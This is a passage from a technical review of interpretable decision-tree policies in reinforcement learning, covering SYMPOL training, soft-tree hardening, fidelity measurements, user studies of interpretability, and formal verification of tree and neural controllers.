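$$S(s) = \text{round}\big(\sigma(s_i - \tau)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

which gives 1 if the variable is above the threshold and 0 if it is below. To choose the variable, each node keeps a score for every variable and uses the one with the highest score. It also keeps a separate threshold for every variable, so a suitable one may be ready when the node switches. The experiments used depth 7, which means 127 questions and 128 leaves. For Cart-Pole, which has four variables, that makes 508 scores and 508 thresholds to train.

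Rounding and picking the highest score both have a gradient of zero almost everywhere. SYMPOL gets around this with the straight-through operator. The tree still rounds when it acts, but the algorithm uses the slope of σ in place of the rounding's gradient.

The grid world shows how this can help. Suppose the tree is "go right if x ≤ 1.8, otherwise go down". Since x is never above 1.5, the agent always goes right and gets stuck in the top right cell. There, σ(1.5 − 1.8) is about 0.43, which rounds to 0, and the slope of σ is about 0.24. If experience shows that "down" is better than "right" in this cell, the gradient from this cell lowers the threshold, which raises σ. After enough such updates, the threshold falls below 1.5, the rounded value becomes 1, and the agent steps down into the goal. The true gradient is zero until the rounded value changes. Other cells may push the threshold up,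 and each update depends on the total gradient across cells.

The straight-through gradient is therefore an approximation, and it may lead training to a worse tree than it could have found. It can't make the description of the tree wrong, because the rewards during training always came from running a hard tree.

*Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (2026) criticises straight-through gradients in trees because they can flow back through all the leaves and change questions that barely affected the output. This objection is weaker against SYMPOL. In the formula for L_l(s), a question gets no gradient from a leaf if any other factor in that leaf's product is zero, so each state updates only the seven questions it passed through. For each of these questions, the gradient compares the leaf the state reached with the one it would have reached if only that answer had been different.

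The updates come from PPO, which also trained some of the Atari agents discussed above. During training each leaf holds a probability for every action, so the tree sometimes tries alternatives. For each action taken, PPO estimates the advantage Â, which is how much better the action was than the policy's average in that state. It then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\big(r_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(r_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\big)\right], \qquad r_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

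The clipping limits how far the policy moves in one round. With ε = 0.2, for example, once PPO has raised the probability of a good action from 0.5 to 0.6, raising it further doesn't improve the objective until PPO collects new experience.

PPO needs a prediction of the return from each state to estimate advantages. In SYMPOL, a neural network called the critic makes that prediction. Nobody has to read the critic, since it plays no part in choosing actions and the engineer can discard it after training. But when Marton, Grams and colleagues gave the critic the same tree architecture and settings as the policy, average performance on five control tasks fell from 0.99 to 0.08, on a scale where the best models score about 1.

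Trees are also unstable to train because a change to the first question can send every state down a different path. SYMPOL therefore collects more experience between updates as training goes on, up to 128 times the initial amount, and enlarges its batches at the same rate. The average score was 0.60 without the extra experience and 0.37 without the larger batches.

After training, a program prunes questions whose answers are already settled. If a variable always lies between 0 and 1, the answer to "is it at most −0.1?" is always no. If an earlier question has shown that the variable is at most 0.5, the answer to "is it at most 0.6?" must be yes. Pruning left an average of 50.5 nodes out of a possible 255.

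Keeping the description exact still takes some care. If a faulty sensor reports a value outside the expected range, the full tree and the pruned tree may act differently, so the engineer should deploy the version that people have read. A diagram with one action per leaf describes a controller that always takes the most probable action, not one that still picks at random as in training. König, Marton and colleagues (2026) formally verified tree policies in *VESPA* and got slightly different results for pruned and unpruned versions of the same trees because of rounding errors near the thresholds.

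### Soft trees that become hard after training

An older approach makes the tree itself smooth during training and hardens it at the end. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced each yes-or-no question with

$$\mu(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(\beta^\top x - \varphi)}}$$

where β holds a weight for every variable, φ is the threshold and α sets how sharp the question is. The result is a number between 0 and 1, and it determines how much weight each branch gets. Every state reaches every leaf to some degree, and the policy is a weighted mixture of all the leaves. This makes gradients easy to compute, but a reader who wants to know the action has to add up the whole tree.

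Silva and colleagues trained their soft trees with PPO after a small analysis in which Q-learning did worse than a policy-gradient method, the family that includes PPO. They used a chain of four states and a tree with one question, for which the best threshold was 2.5. Q-learning's updates stopped at five different thresholds, four of them wrong, while the policy-gradient updates stopped only at about 2.465.

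The trained tree is made readable by simplifying its nodes and leaves. Each node keeps only the variable with the largest weight, its threshold is divided by that weight, and its test becomes a strict yes-or-no comparison. Each leaf keeps only its top-ranked action.

This can do a lot of damage. Marton, Grams and colleagues print a soft tree for Cart-Pole whose first question is

$$\sigma(-1.14\,x - 0.30\,v + 0.94\,\theta + 0.11\,\omega + 0.99)$$

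where x and v are the cart's position and velocity, and θ and ω are the pole's angle and angular velocity. The largest weight is 0.94, so the recipe as Silva and colleagues write it keeps only the angle and asks whether θ is above −0.99/0.94, or about −1.05 radians. But the standard version of the task ends as soon as the pole leans by more than about 0.21 radians. The answer would always be yes, and half of the tree would never run. If the recipe ignored the signs of the weights, it would choose the cart's position instead, and the question would no longer involve the pole at all.

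Silva and colleagues found that the damage from hardening varied. On Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, a soft tree averaged 97.9, a neural network averaged 87.7, and the hardened tree averaged −88. On Cart-Pole, hardening lowered the return only from 500 to 499.5. They also trained rule lists, which are trees where one answer to each question leads straight to an action. In a small StarCraft II battle, hardening cut the best rule list's score from 11.3 to 0.7.

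The conversion is still in use. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) hardens its trees by picking the variable with the largest weight in each node.

Another option is to simplify the soft tree's questions and deploy it without converting it. Yang (2026), in *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation*, adds a term to the training objective that rewards each node for putting most of its weight on a few variables. Yang measures this concentration on a scale from 0, for equal weights, to 1, for a single variable. In a Cart-Pole run, the average rose from 0.13 to 0.72. By Yang's formula, a node at 0.13 uses the equivalent of about 2.9 of the four variables, and a node at 0.72 uses about 1.3. Skipping the conversion avoids information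 loss, but readers still have to combine all the branches to find the action. Yang ran only two random seeds per task and calls the evidence on control preliminary.

### Measuring the information loss

Marton, Grams and colleagues compared these approaches on five control tasks. For the distilled trees, they trained a network, recorded 25 episodes of its behaviour (about 12,500 state-action pairs), and fitted trees of depth 5 and 8 to those pairs. For the discretised soft trees, they used a refined version of Silva and colleagues' procedure. They trained each method five times and tested each run on five episodes.

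Cohen's d measures the loss here. It is the average return of the trained model in validation minus the average return of the final policy in testing, divided by the typical spread of the returns. A positive value means that the final policy did worse, and values above 0.8 conventionally count as large.

| | Cart-Pole | Acrobot | Lunar Lander | MountainCar | Pendulum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
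| SYMPOL | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.37 | −1.04 | 0.47 | −0.019 |
| Distilled tree, depth 5 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 4.78 | −2.01 | 13.12 | 3.449 |
| Distilled tree, depth 8 | 1.21 | 0.34 | 8.16 | −1.17 | 4.10 | 2.527 |
| Discretised soft tree | 4.08 | 0.98 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 7.57 | 3.126 |
| Network, not converted | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.34 | −0.04 | 1.20 | 0.306 |
| Soft tree, not converted | 0.00 | −0.63 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.040 |

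The averages clearly favour SYMPOL, but part of every number in the table is the ordinary difference between validation and test episodes. The network in the fifth row was never converted, and it still has a mean of 0.306, with a large effect on Pendulum. SYMPOL's mean is close to zero partly because its MountainCar trees did better in testing than in validation, which cancels out small drops elsewhere. Without MountainCar, its mean would be about 0.24.

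The distilled trees' averages depend heavily on single tasks. Pendulum, where the return fell from −169 to −1,251, accounts for about three quarters of the depth-5 total, and without it the mean would be about 1.0. On MountainCar, the distilled trees slightly outperformed their network. Cohen's d is also an unreliable guide to the size of a loss because it divides by the spread. On Lunar Lander, the return fell from 256 to −197 at depth 5 and to −150 at depth 8, but the smaller fall has the larger d.

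There is little sign that a better distillation method would have reduced the losses. VIPER earned about the same reward as the simpler distilled trees on the three tasks where the researchers could apply it. VIPER can't handle continuous actions, so they could not use it on Pendulum.

The discretised soft trees may have performed worse than they needed to, because the researchers tuned them for their return before the conversion and not after it. On Cart-Pole, the return fell from 500 to 128 after conversion, whereas Silva and colleagues lost almost nothing on the same task. But Silva and colleagues converted only their best agents from a range of tree sizes, so their result is probably optimistic.

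The table measures changes in return, not whether two policies choose the same actions. Every hard tree in it, including the worst, is an exact description of its own behaviour. SYMPOL's tree is exact because of how the method works, not because its change in return was −0.019. That figure also doesn't show that the tree performs as well as a network. On Lunar Lander, SYMPOL averaged −57 and the network averaged 241. Marton's doctoral thesis, *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), describes the result as interpretable reinforcement learning "without information loss", which is accurate only in the sense that nothing is lost between training and deployment.

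### What an exact description leaves out

An exact tree shows which action follows from which inputs, but not what the inputs mean, as with the unexplained "feature 12" in the Ms. Pac-Man tree. If another program computes the inputs from raw sensor data, the tree describes only the last step of the calculation and won't reveal errors in earlier steps.

It also doesn't show where the actions lead. Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, study this problem, and Schilling and colleagues' slides for the work include a Cart-Pole tree with only two questions. It chooses an action every 0.02 seconds:

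- If the pole leans left by at least 0.014 radians (about 0.8 degrees), push left.
- Otherwise, if the pole is turning left at 0.201 radians per second or faster, push left.
- Otherwise, push right.

Anyone can work out the tree's action in any state within seconds, and can easily see that the tree ignores the cart's position. In the usual version of the task, an episode ends if the cart moves more than 2.4 metres from the centre of the track. Will this tree keep the cart within that limit?

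To hold a pole at a constant small lean of θ radians, the cart has to accelerate in the direction of the lean at about 9.8 × θ metres per second squared. If the pole wobbles but doesn't fall, the same holds roughly for its average lean. A cart that starts at rest in the centre then travels about

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 9.8 \times \bar\theta \times t^2$$

metres in t seconds, where θ̄ is the average lean. With an average lean of 0.01 radians, it leaves the track after 7 seconds, or 350 steps. With 0.004 radians, it has moved 1.96 metres after 500 steps, which is where the standard test ends with a perfect score. It would leave the track about 50 steps later.

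The outcome therefore depends on a few thousandths of a radian in the average lean. That average results from the thresholds, the physics of the pole and the timing of the pushes, so a reader can't find it in the tree alone and would need to simulate the system or prove something about it.

Real trees have the same problem. König and colleagues could not prove that any of six Cart-Pole trees, three from VIPER and three from SYMPOL, stays safe for 200 steps, although all had returns of at least 490 out of 500. For four of them, the verifier's approximations or memory limit may explain the failed proof. They found actual failures in the other two, both VIPER trees. One has a depth of 3 and therefore at most eight leaves. The other failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so ordinary testing would almost certainly miss its failures.

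In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley until it can climb out. The main rule in the SYMPOL tree published by Marton, Grams and colleagues is to accelerate in whichever direction the car is already moving. König and colleagues checked twelve SYMPOL policies for this task and could prove that the car reaches the top within 200 steps for only 55.7% of the starting regions on average. Nearly all the remaining regions contained a starting point from which the car missed that deadline. The trees had not learned to meet it because the standard training task allows more time. Nobody could have worked out the 55.7% figure by reading the tree, even though its main rule looks like a complete solution.

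Schilling and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide, for every system controlled by a known decision tree, whether the system will stay safe forever, even if its own dynamics are as simple as possible. With a time limit, the question is decidable but PSPACE-complete, so every known method takes exponentially long in the worst case. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a similar result for agents in general, even when the verifier can read the agent's full description. Both are worst-case results, so a particular small tree may still be easy to check.

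The tree also doesn't show the reason for a rule. Silva and colleagues trained drones to follow two simulated wildfires, and their best readable tree never sends a drone south or east because fires in the simulator always spread from the southeast to the northwest. A firefighter who reads the tree can see this rule, but has to know about the training fires to understand it. Otherwise, they might take the rule for a sensible tactic and use it when the wind blows the other way. Marton, Grams and colleagues found a similar flaw in one of their own trees, which had learned to follow a wall instead of looking for the goal.

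A tree also cannot show whether its designers rewarded the right thing. The reward in the wildfire task depends only on how far each fire is from the nearest drone, so the ideal position is directly above the flames. If heat could bring down a drone, the reward would not discourage it from flying there. A tree trained on that reward could be a perfect description of the drone's behaviour, and the drone could still be lost.

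## What people and verification tools can check in a tree

An exact description of a controller helps only if someone can use it to find the controller's faults. In several small game worlds, researchers have found faults by reading trees they had trained themselves. It is less clear how well other people would do. Some faults are so rare, or depend so much on physics, that only a verification program is likely to find them.

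### Faults that researchers found by reading

DistShift is a grid world in which an agent must reach a goal without stepping into lava. During training, the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava never moves. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues trained a SYMPOL tree on this task. Each split in the tree depends on whether a particular object is in a particular cell of the agent's 3 × 3 view. The tree earned an average reward of 0.939, compared with 0.951 for a neural network, so a reader could not tell from its score that anything was wrong.

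Reading the tree showed that the agent reached the goal only because the wall led there. The tree's rules amount to keeping an empty cell on the agent's left, which makes it follow the wall, and not stepping into lava. It has no rule for getting around lava. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava to random positions, the agent got stuck. They then retrained it on maps randomised in the same way. With the new tree, the agent avoids lava and walls, recognises the goal and walks into it, and solves the randomised maps.

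DistShift was built to expose agents that learn the wrong goal, so the researchers had reason to suspect this fault. Neural policies behaved in the same way, and testing them on the randomised maps would have exposed the fault too. But the researchers first had to think of that test, and they got the idea from reading the tree.

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found a fault in Pong that they hadn't been looking for. Their agents work from a list of the objects on the screen and the relations between them, such as distance. A small network learns to play from these relations, and VIPER then turns the network into a tree.

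In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The tree chose its moves from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This led the researchers to examine the opponent's play and notice that its paddle follows the ball with a short delay. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation above 0.99. Because the ball flickers on the screen, the opponent's paddle may even be a more reliable guide than the ball itself.

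To test this explanation, which came from the tree, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Their own agents and ordinary neural agents trained on pixels both fell to the level of random play, which confirmed the explanation for the neural agents as well. Heat maps of the neural agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked like a sensible basis for playing Pong. When the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained, the new agent could play both versions.

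### Editing a policy without retraining

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, corrected the same Pong fault without retraining. Their method, INTERPRETER, imitates a neural policy with a tree and writes the tree as a Python program of nested if-else statements. Each test in the program uses either one variable or the difference between two. One of the six tests in their Pong program used the opponent's height, which they replaced with the ball's height. The edited program played the normal game as well as before and no longer got worse against an opponent that stands still after returning the ball.

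They also edited a program for Seaquest, in which the player steers a submarine. According to the manual, players should retrieve divers, but the agent earned its reward by killing enemies and got nothing for bringing collected divers to the surface, so it seldom did. They added one line at the top of the 32-node program to make the submarine surface when it has collected a diver. The share of cases in which the agent saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

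Whenever the new line applies, it overrides the other 32 nodes, whatever their purpose. An editor can see exactly when that happens but still has to rerun the game to learn what else the edit changed. Also, only someone who knew from the manual that the aim is to rescue divers could recognize the missing rule about surfacing as a fault.

In DistShift, Pong and Seaquest, the researchers who developed the methods read the trees themselves. They knew the games and understood the input variables. The closest to an independent reader was an expert from an international agricultural research organisation, who looked at an INTERPRETER program for fertilising maize. The program exactly reproduces a rule written by a human expert. The outside expert confirmed that the variables it relies on most fit agronomic principles, but this doesn't show whether the expert would have noticed a bad rule.

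The maize program also tests whether the amount of nitrogen minus the number of days since planting is below −39.5. This difference is as easy to calculate as the difference between two heights in Pong, but it has no obvious meaning, whereas the difference between heights is a distance, which is easy to picture.

### Two ways to follow a policy by hand

Simulatability can mean that a person can work out a single action by hand, or that they can read the whole policy. In a tree, these can take very different amounts of work. Finding an action in a tree with ten levels of questions and 1,024 leaves takes only ten comparisons, but reading the whole tree means going through 1,023 questions. In a small network, by contrast, nearly every weight may affect every action.

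Studies with people are slow and expensive, so Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, propose two measurable proxies for human effort. They use the time a computer needs to produce an action for the effort of working one out, and the program's size in bytes for the effort of reading it all. To compare policies fairly, they first rewrite each one as plain Python that performs one simple operation after another. Without this step, policies of the same type got nearly identical scores even when their parameter counts differed greatly.

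They applied the proxies to policies that imitate neural experts, including linear formulas, trees of different sizes and small networks. Trees did better than networks on the time measure in classic control tasks such as Cart-Pole. However, a network's program could be smaller than that of a tree with a similar number of parameters. An operator who wants to check one alarming action would therefore prefer the tree, while an inspector who has to read the whole policy before deployment might prefer the network, if program size is a good guide to reading effort.

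They may not be. One of the examples in the paper is a linear policy for MountainCar. With x for the car's position and v for its velocity, the policy calculates three scores and takes the action with the highest:

- Push left: 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575
- Don't push: −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.630
- Push right: −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

At x = −0.5 and v = 0.01, the scores are about −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so the program pushes the car right. The program is a few lines long and runs almost instantly, but most people would need a calculator to follow it. The main rule of SYMPOL's MountainCar tree is to accelerate in the direction the car is already moving, which most people could apply in their heads. The proxies measure a processor's work, so they don't capture how hard it is for a person to multiply by 30.830.

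Kohler and colleagues point out that their rankings match older user studies, in which people found trees easier to understand than equations. This supports the order, but it doesn't show that a program with half as many bytes takes half as long to understand. They also raise a difficulty specific to controllers, where an operator may have to go through the policy many times in one episode. Following the ten-level tree for 200 steps takes 2,000 comparisons, and the operator also has to know what each action does to the state.

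### How other people do

Few researchers have given learned tree policies to people who didn't build them, and some of those who did asked only for opinions. Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to rate Pong policies from four methods on how well they could see what each input does and whether the agent acts for the right reasons. INTERPRETER, one of the four methods, got the highest ratings. But people can find a program clear and still misread it, and machine-learning practitioners aren't representative of nurses or building managers.

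In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) measured what people could do with a model. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments. The first experiment randomly assigned 1,250 participants to five groups. One group had no model. The other four had a linear model that used either two or eight features of an apartment, with its formula either shown or hidden. All four groups saw the same prediction for a given apartment, so any difference between them came from how the model was presented.

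Participants who saw the formula of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what the model would predict, as advocates of simple models expect. But they didn't follow their model's predictions more closely than participants who had the eight-feature model without a formula. Following the predictions more closely would have helped them, because the model was more accurate than they were.

The last two apartments in the test had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. Participants who had seen a formula were less likely to correct these mistakes. The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the unusual apartments. In the fourth experiment, they told some participants which apartments were unusual, and the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. It had also shrunk in an experiment where people made their own estimate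 before they saw the model.

The participants judged a price formula rather than supervising a tree policy, so the results may not carry over. The tasks are similar, though, because an operator watching an insulin controller also has to notice when a situation is unlike those the policy was built for. If the results do carry over, the screen that shows the tree should also flag unusual states.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested a task closer to approving a controller. They asked 62 people to judge rules for a robot team playing capture the flag on a grid. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "always stay away from this area until time 10". A set of rules was valid only if *every* plan that satisfied it would win. Participants could also answer that no plan satisfied the rules, or that some plan satisfied them and still lost.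 Each person judged 30 cases, shown as formulas, indented English text or decision trees.

On average, participants were right 45% of the time. Half the cases were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. The format made no significant difference, although many participants preferred the text. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

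The errors also tended to be dangerous. Most answers were correct when a set of rules was valid, but most were wrong when the rules allowed the robots to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. Someone who approves a controller after following it through a few successful episodes makes the same mistake.

The study shows how badly people can do at a question about all possible outcomes, even with short rules and a simple game. It doesn't show that people misread policy trees, because its trees described which plans were allowed, whereas a policy tree gives one action for each state and is easier to follow. But an inspector still faces a question about all possible outcomes when asking whether the two-question Cart-Pole tree keeps the cart on its track.

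The roboticist Matthew Gombolay and his collaborators have studied more directly how people work with tree policies. In a user study, Silva and colleagues, from this group, found a tree and a rule list significantly easier to interpret than a neural network. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2021) then examined performance. Participants worked with an artificial teammate in the building game Minecraft, and some could see its policy as a decision tree. Explanations helped people understand what the teammate was doing. Novices benefited, though with some mental effort, but experts performed worse with the explanations than without them, apparently because reading took attention away from the task.

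The same group also let ordinary users edit trees. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Munje and colleagues (2024) had 50 participants play a cooperative cooking game with different kinds of artificial teammate. Teams improved more when people could change the teammate's tree than when they could only read it. Black-box teammates still led to better team performance than tree-based ones, and every learned teammate did worse than a simple hand-written strategy. Ordinary users can evidently make useful edits, but the edits didn't make up for a weaker starting policy.

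More recent work hasn't settled the matter. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a better test than a rating, in which participants use an explanation of an agent's behaviour in a simulated rescue mission to predict its next move. But the participants read plain-English explanations rather than trees. Ringer and Tokic, who shorten trees by pruning, measured interpretability by the number of leaves and wrote in August 2026 that controlled user studies are still needed.

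### How a tree becomes constraints for a solver

People find it hard to consider every possible case, but a solver does this routinely. A solver is a program that takes a list of constraints and either finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that there are none. A tree is easy to write in this form. Let C_l(s) stand for all the answers that lead to leaf l, and let a_l be the action in that leaf. The whole policy is then

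$$\bigvee_{l} \big( C_l(s) \wedge a = a_l \big)$$

where ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". To check whether the controller ever takes a forbidden action in some region of the state space, an engineer adds the region and the action to the constraints and runs the solver. "Unsatisfiable" means the controller never does it. Otherwise, the solver returns a state in which it does.

The two-question Cart-Pole tree pushes left if θ ≤ −0.014 or ω ≤ −0.201, where θ is the pole's angle and ω its angular velocity, and otherwise pushes right. An engineer can check whether it ever pushes left while the pole leans clearly to the right, with θ above 0.05, by looking at the two leaves that push left. The leaf for θ ≤ −0.014 excludes such states, but the other includes some, such as θ = 0.06 and ω = −0.3, where the pole leans right but is already swinging back to the left.

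The solver is correct, but the engineer still has to decide whether this is a fault. Pushing left may well be the right way to slow the swing. If so, the property was badly chosen, and the engineer should exclude states in which the pole is already swinging back.

Questions about a whole episode need more constraints. The engineer makes a copy of the state for every time step and links the copies with the tree π and a model f of the physics:

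$$s_0 \in I \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{t=0}^{T-1} \big( a_t = \pi(s_t) \wedge s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t) \big) \;\wedge\; \bigvee_{t=0}^{T} s_t \in U$$

Here I is the set of possible starting states and U is the set of unsafe ones. If these constraints have no solution, the controller can't reach an unsafe state within T steps. A tree with three leaves allows up to 3²⁰⁰ sequences of leaves over 200 steps, or about 10⁹⁵. Most are physically impossible and the solver can rule out many at once, but long episodes can still be too hard for it to solve. The proof covers only the model f. If the real cart has more friction than the model, the result may not apply.

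In 2018, Bastani and colleagues used methods of this kind with VIPER to prove one property of each of three trees. The first tree plays a version of Pong in which the inputs are positions and speeds, and it keeps the same action when those inputs change slightly. The second never loses a simplified Pong game. The third keeps a pole stable, meaning that the pole returns to upright after a small disturbance.

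The proof about the simplified game covers play of any length. No algorithm can decide such questions for every system, but some systems allow a proof by induction. For example, if a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen always returns there within a fixed number of steps without the player losing, the same argument applies again from that point, so the player never loses.

The formula above checks the state only at separate moments, and a real system might become unsafe between them. Schilling, Lukina and colleagues developed the first algorithm that verifies tree-controlled systems directly in continuous time. It starts with a set of states and calculates a region that contains every state the system could reach before the next decision. It then splits that region at the tree's thresholds and repeats the calculation for each piece, using the action of its leaf. If none of the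 regions contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the period they cover. The regions are somewhat too large, however, so they may include an unsafe state that the real system can't reach. Schilling and colleagues used the algorithm to verify several distilled trees for nonlinear systems.

### Trees that only a program can check

Verification programs can also handle trees that are far too large to read. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, studied teams of simulated drones that exchange messages while looking for three targets on a 20 × 20 grid. They fitted a tree to each drone's network. In the main experiment, with five drones, each tree is at most 15 levels deep and has about 1,800 internal nodes. At 20 levels, the trees have about 4,200.

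A person could find a drone's action by answering at most 15 questions in its tree. Reading the whole tree would take five hours at ten seconds per question, and the other four drones have their own trees. Farooq and Iqbal call the full trees "verifiable artifacts" and suggest that auditors read extracts of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to collision-prone leaves.

They translated the trees into input for PRISM, a model checker, and tested 18 properties, such as a limit of 1% on the probability of a collision within an episode. The drones met 16 of them, including all five safety limits. The two they failed were about capturing all the targets in time and dividing up roles. Checking took 52 minutes for five drones and almost four hours for seven.

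The calculation is less strict than the proofs for single trees. PRISM examined the drones two at a time and represented the others by probabilities estimated from 1,000 simulated episodes. Its model also sometimes replaced a tree's action with a random one, at a rate based on how often the tree's action had differed from the network's. The random actions raised the collision probability only slightly, from 0.25% to 0.3%.

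The estimated probabilities are a bigger problem. For seven drones, Farooq and Iqbal put the worst-case error from this source at 1.68 percentage points and write that the collision probability would still be well below 1%. But they estimate that probability at 0.41%, and adding 1.68 points gives about 2.1%, so it isn't guaranteed to stay below 1%.

Their aim was to learn about the networks, which stay in control of the drones, so the fidelity gap returns. The trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9% of test cases. If ε is the rate of disagreement and H the number of steps in an episode, the probability of a bad event under the networks is at most

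$$p_{\text{tree}} + H\varepsilon = 0.003 + 200 \times 0.021 \approx 4.2$$

A probability can't exceed 1 anyway, so this bound guarantees nothing, as Farooq and Iqbal say themselves. They therefore ran the networks in 10,000 simulated episodes and compared the results:

| Event within an episode | Trees, by model checking | Networks, by simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Boundary violation | 2.1% | 1.8% |
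| Drones always keep their minimum distance | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| At least one target captured | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| All targets captured | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Coordinated capture | 82.4% | 86.1% |

The safety figures for the trees and the networks are close, partly because only 7% of the disagreements occurred when drones were near a collision. This is good evidence that the trees resemble the networks under the tested conditions. But the evidence about the networks comes from simulation, which engineers would also use to test them without any trees. If the drones ran the trees instead, findings about the trees wouldn't need to hold for the networks, though the estimates for the other drones would still limit the result.

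### Networks can be verified too

Engineers can sometimes prove properties of a controller without a tree. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. An early version stored its advice in a lookup table of about two gigabytes. Researchers compressed the table into 45 neural networks, each with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built a solver for such networks and used it to prove properties of ACAS Xu. One is that a network doesn't report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Such proofs are difficult because each neuron passes its input on if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. With 300 neurons, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns of "on" and "off", or about 10⁹⁰, and each can give a different formula for the output. Most of these patterns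 never occur, but the solver has to establish that. With a tree of 1,801 leaves, a program can check all 1,801 regions one by one.

Kohler and colleagues measured this growth in small networks. For each task, they generated 500 random questions about whether a network could output an action within some range when the state was in a given region, and timed the proofs that it couldn't. Proof time rose exponentially with network size. They didn't time trees in the same experiment because trees require a different solver, which would make the times incomparable. They make the same objection to the VIPER paper's claim that trees are faster to verify. Trees do have a mathematical advantage for questions about single decisions, but a comparison of running times partly measures the quality of the solvers.

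The solvers for networks have also improved a lot since 2017. ACAS Xu is now a standard benchmark in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for these solvers, and leading tools such as α,β-CROWN can verify properties of some image networks with millions of weights, far more parameters than the drones' trees have. But these properties are usually narrow, for example that small changes to the pixels of one image don't change the network's answer.

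A proof about single pieces of advice doesn't establish that a controller will prevent collisions. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, analysed whole encounters between two aircraft. Even assuming perfect sensors, instant responses to the advice and an intruder that flies straight, they found encounters in which an aircraft that followed the networks' advice would collide. Trees have this problem too, as the unsuccessful attempts to prove small Cart-Pole trees safe show. Much of the difficulty of verifying a long episode comes from the motion of the system, so replacing the network with a tree removes only part of that difficulty.

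Verifiability is therefore only a moderate argument for trees. It is strongest when the property covers many time steps, because the solver has to evaluate the policy at each step and a tree adds fewer cases each time than a network does. For properties of single decisions, existing tools may already be good enough to verify a network of ACAS Xu's size.

A reader can find a fault in a small tree without knowing in advance what to look for, whereas a solver checks only the properties it is given. If the only property had been that the DistShift agent reaches the goal on the training map, the solver would have proved it without flagging the wall-following rule. But reading won't find every fault either. One of VIPER's Cart-Pole trees fails only from a few rare starting states, and a reader couldn't have identified those states from the tree's rules.

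## How much performance a tree policy gives up

A tree that people can read and check may still be a poor controller. On Lunar Lander, for example, SYMPOL's trees scored almost 300 points below a neural network. Part of such a gap may come from limiting the policy to a small tree, and part from failing to find the best small tree.

### Two costs in one number

Let J\* be the return of the best possible policy, and let J\*ₖ be the return of the best tree with at most k leaves, where k is the largest size that readers will accept. If training produces a tree π̂ within this limit, its shortfall is

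$$J^* - J(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{(J^* - J^*_k)}_{\text{restriction cost}} + \underbrace{(J^*_k - J(\hat\pi))}_{\text{search cost}}$$

Both costs are easy to calculate in the four-cell grid world. If the agent is equally likely to start in any cell, an optimal policy has an average return of about 99. A tree with no questions has to take the same action everywhere. The best such tree always goes right (or always goes down) and averages 49.75, so its whole shortfall is restriction cost. The one-question tree "right if x ≤ 1, otherwise left" also averages 49.75, so a benchmark table would show the same number for both trees. But a different one-question tree is optimal, so the whole shortfall of this one is search cost.

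On larger tasks, researchers rarely know J\* or J\*ₖ. They usually compare the tree with a trained network instead, and the network has a shortfall of its own:

$$J(\pi_{\text{net}}) - J(\hat\pi) = \text{restriction cost} + \text{search cost} - \big(J^* - J(\pi_{\text{net}})\big)$$

A tree can therefore look good because somebody trained the network badly.

If a tree with 30 leaves earns a return of 200, then the best tree with 30 leaves earns at least 200. So does the best tree with 1,000 leaves, since a larger tree can do anything a smaller one can. Finding a good tree therefore limits how much return could be lost by restricting the policy to a tree. We learn little about that loss from a bad tree, because a better one of the same size may exist.

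### Many models that are almost equally good

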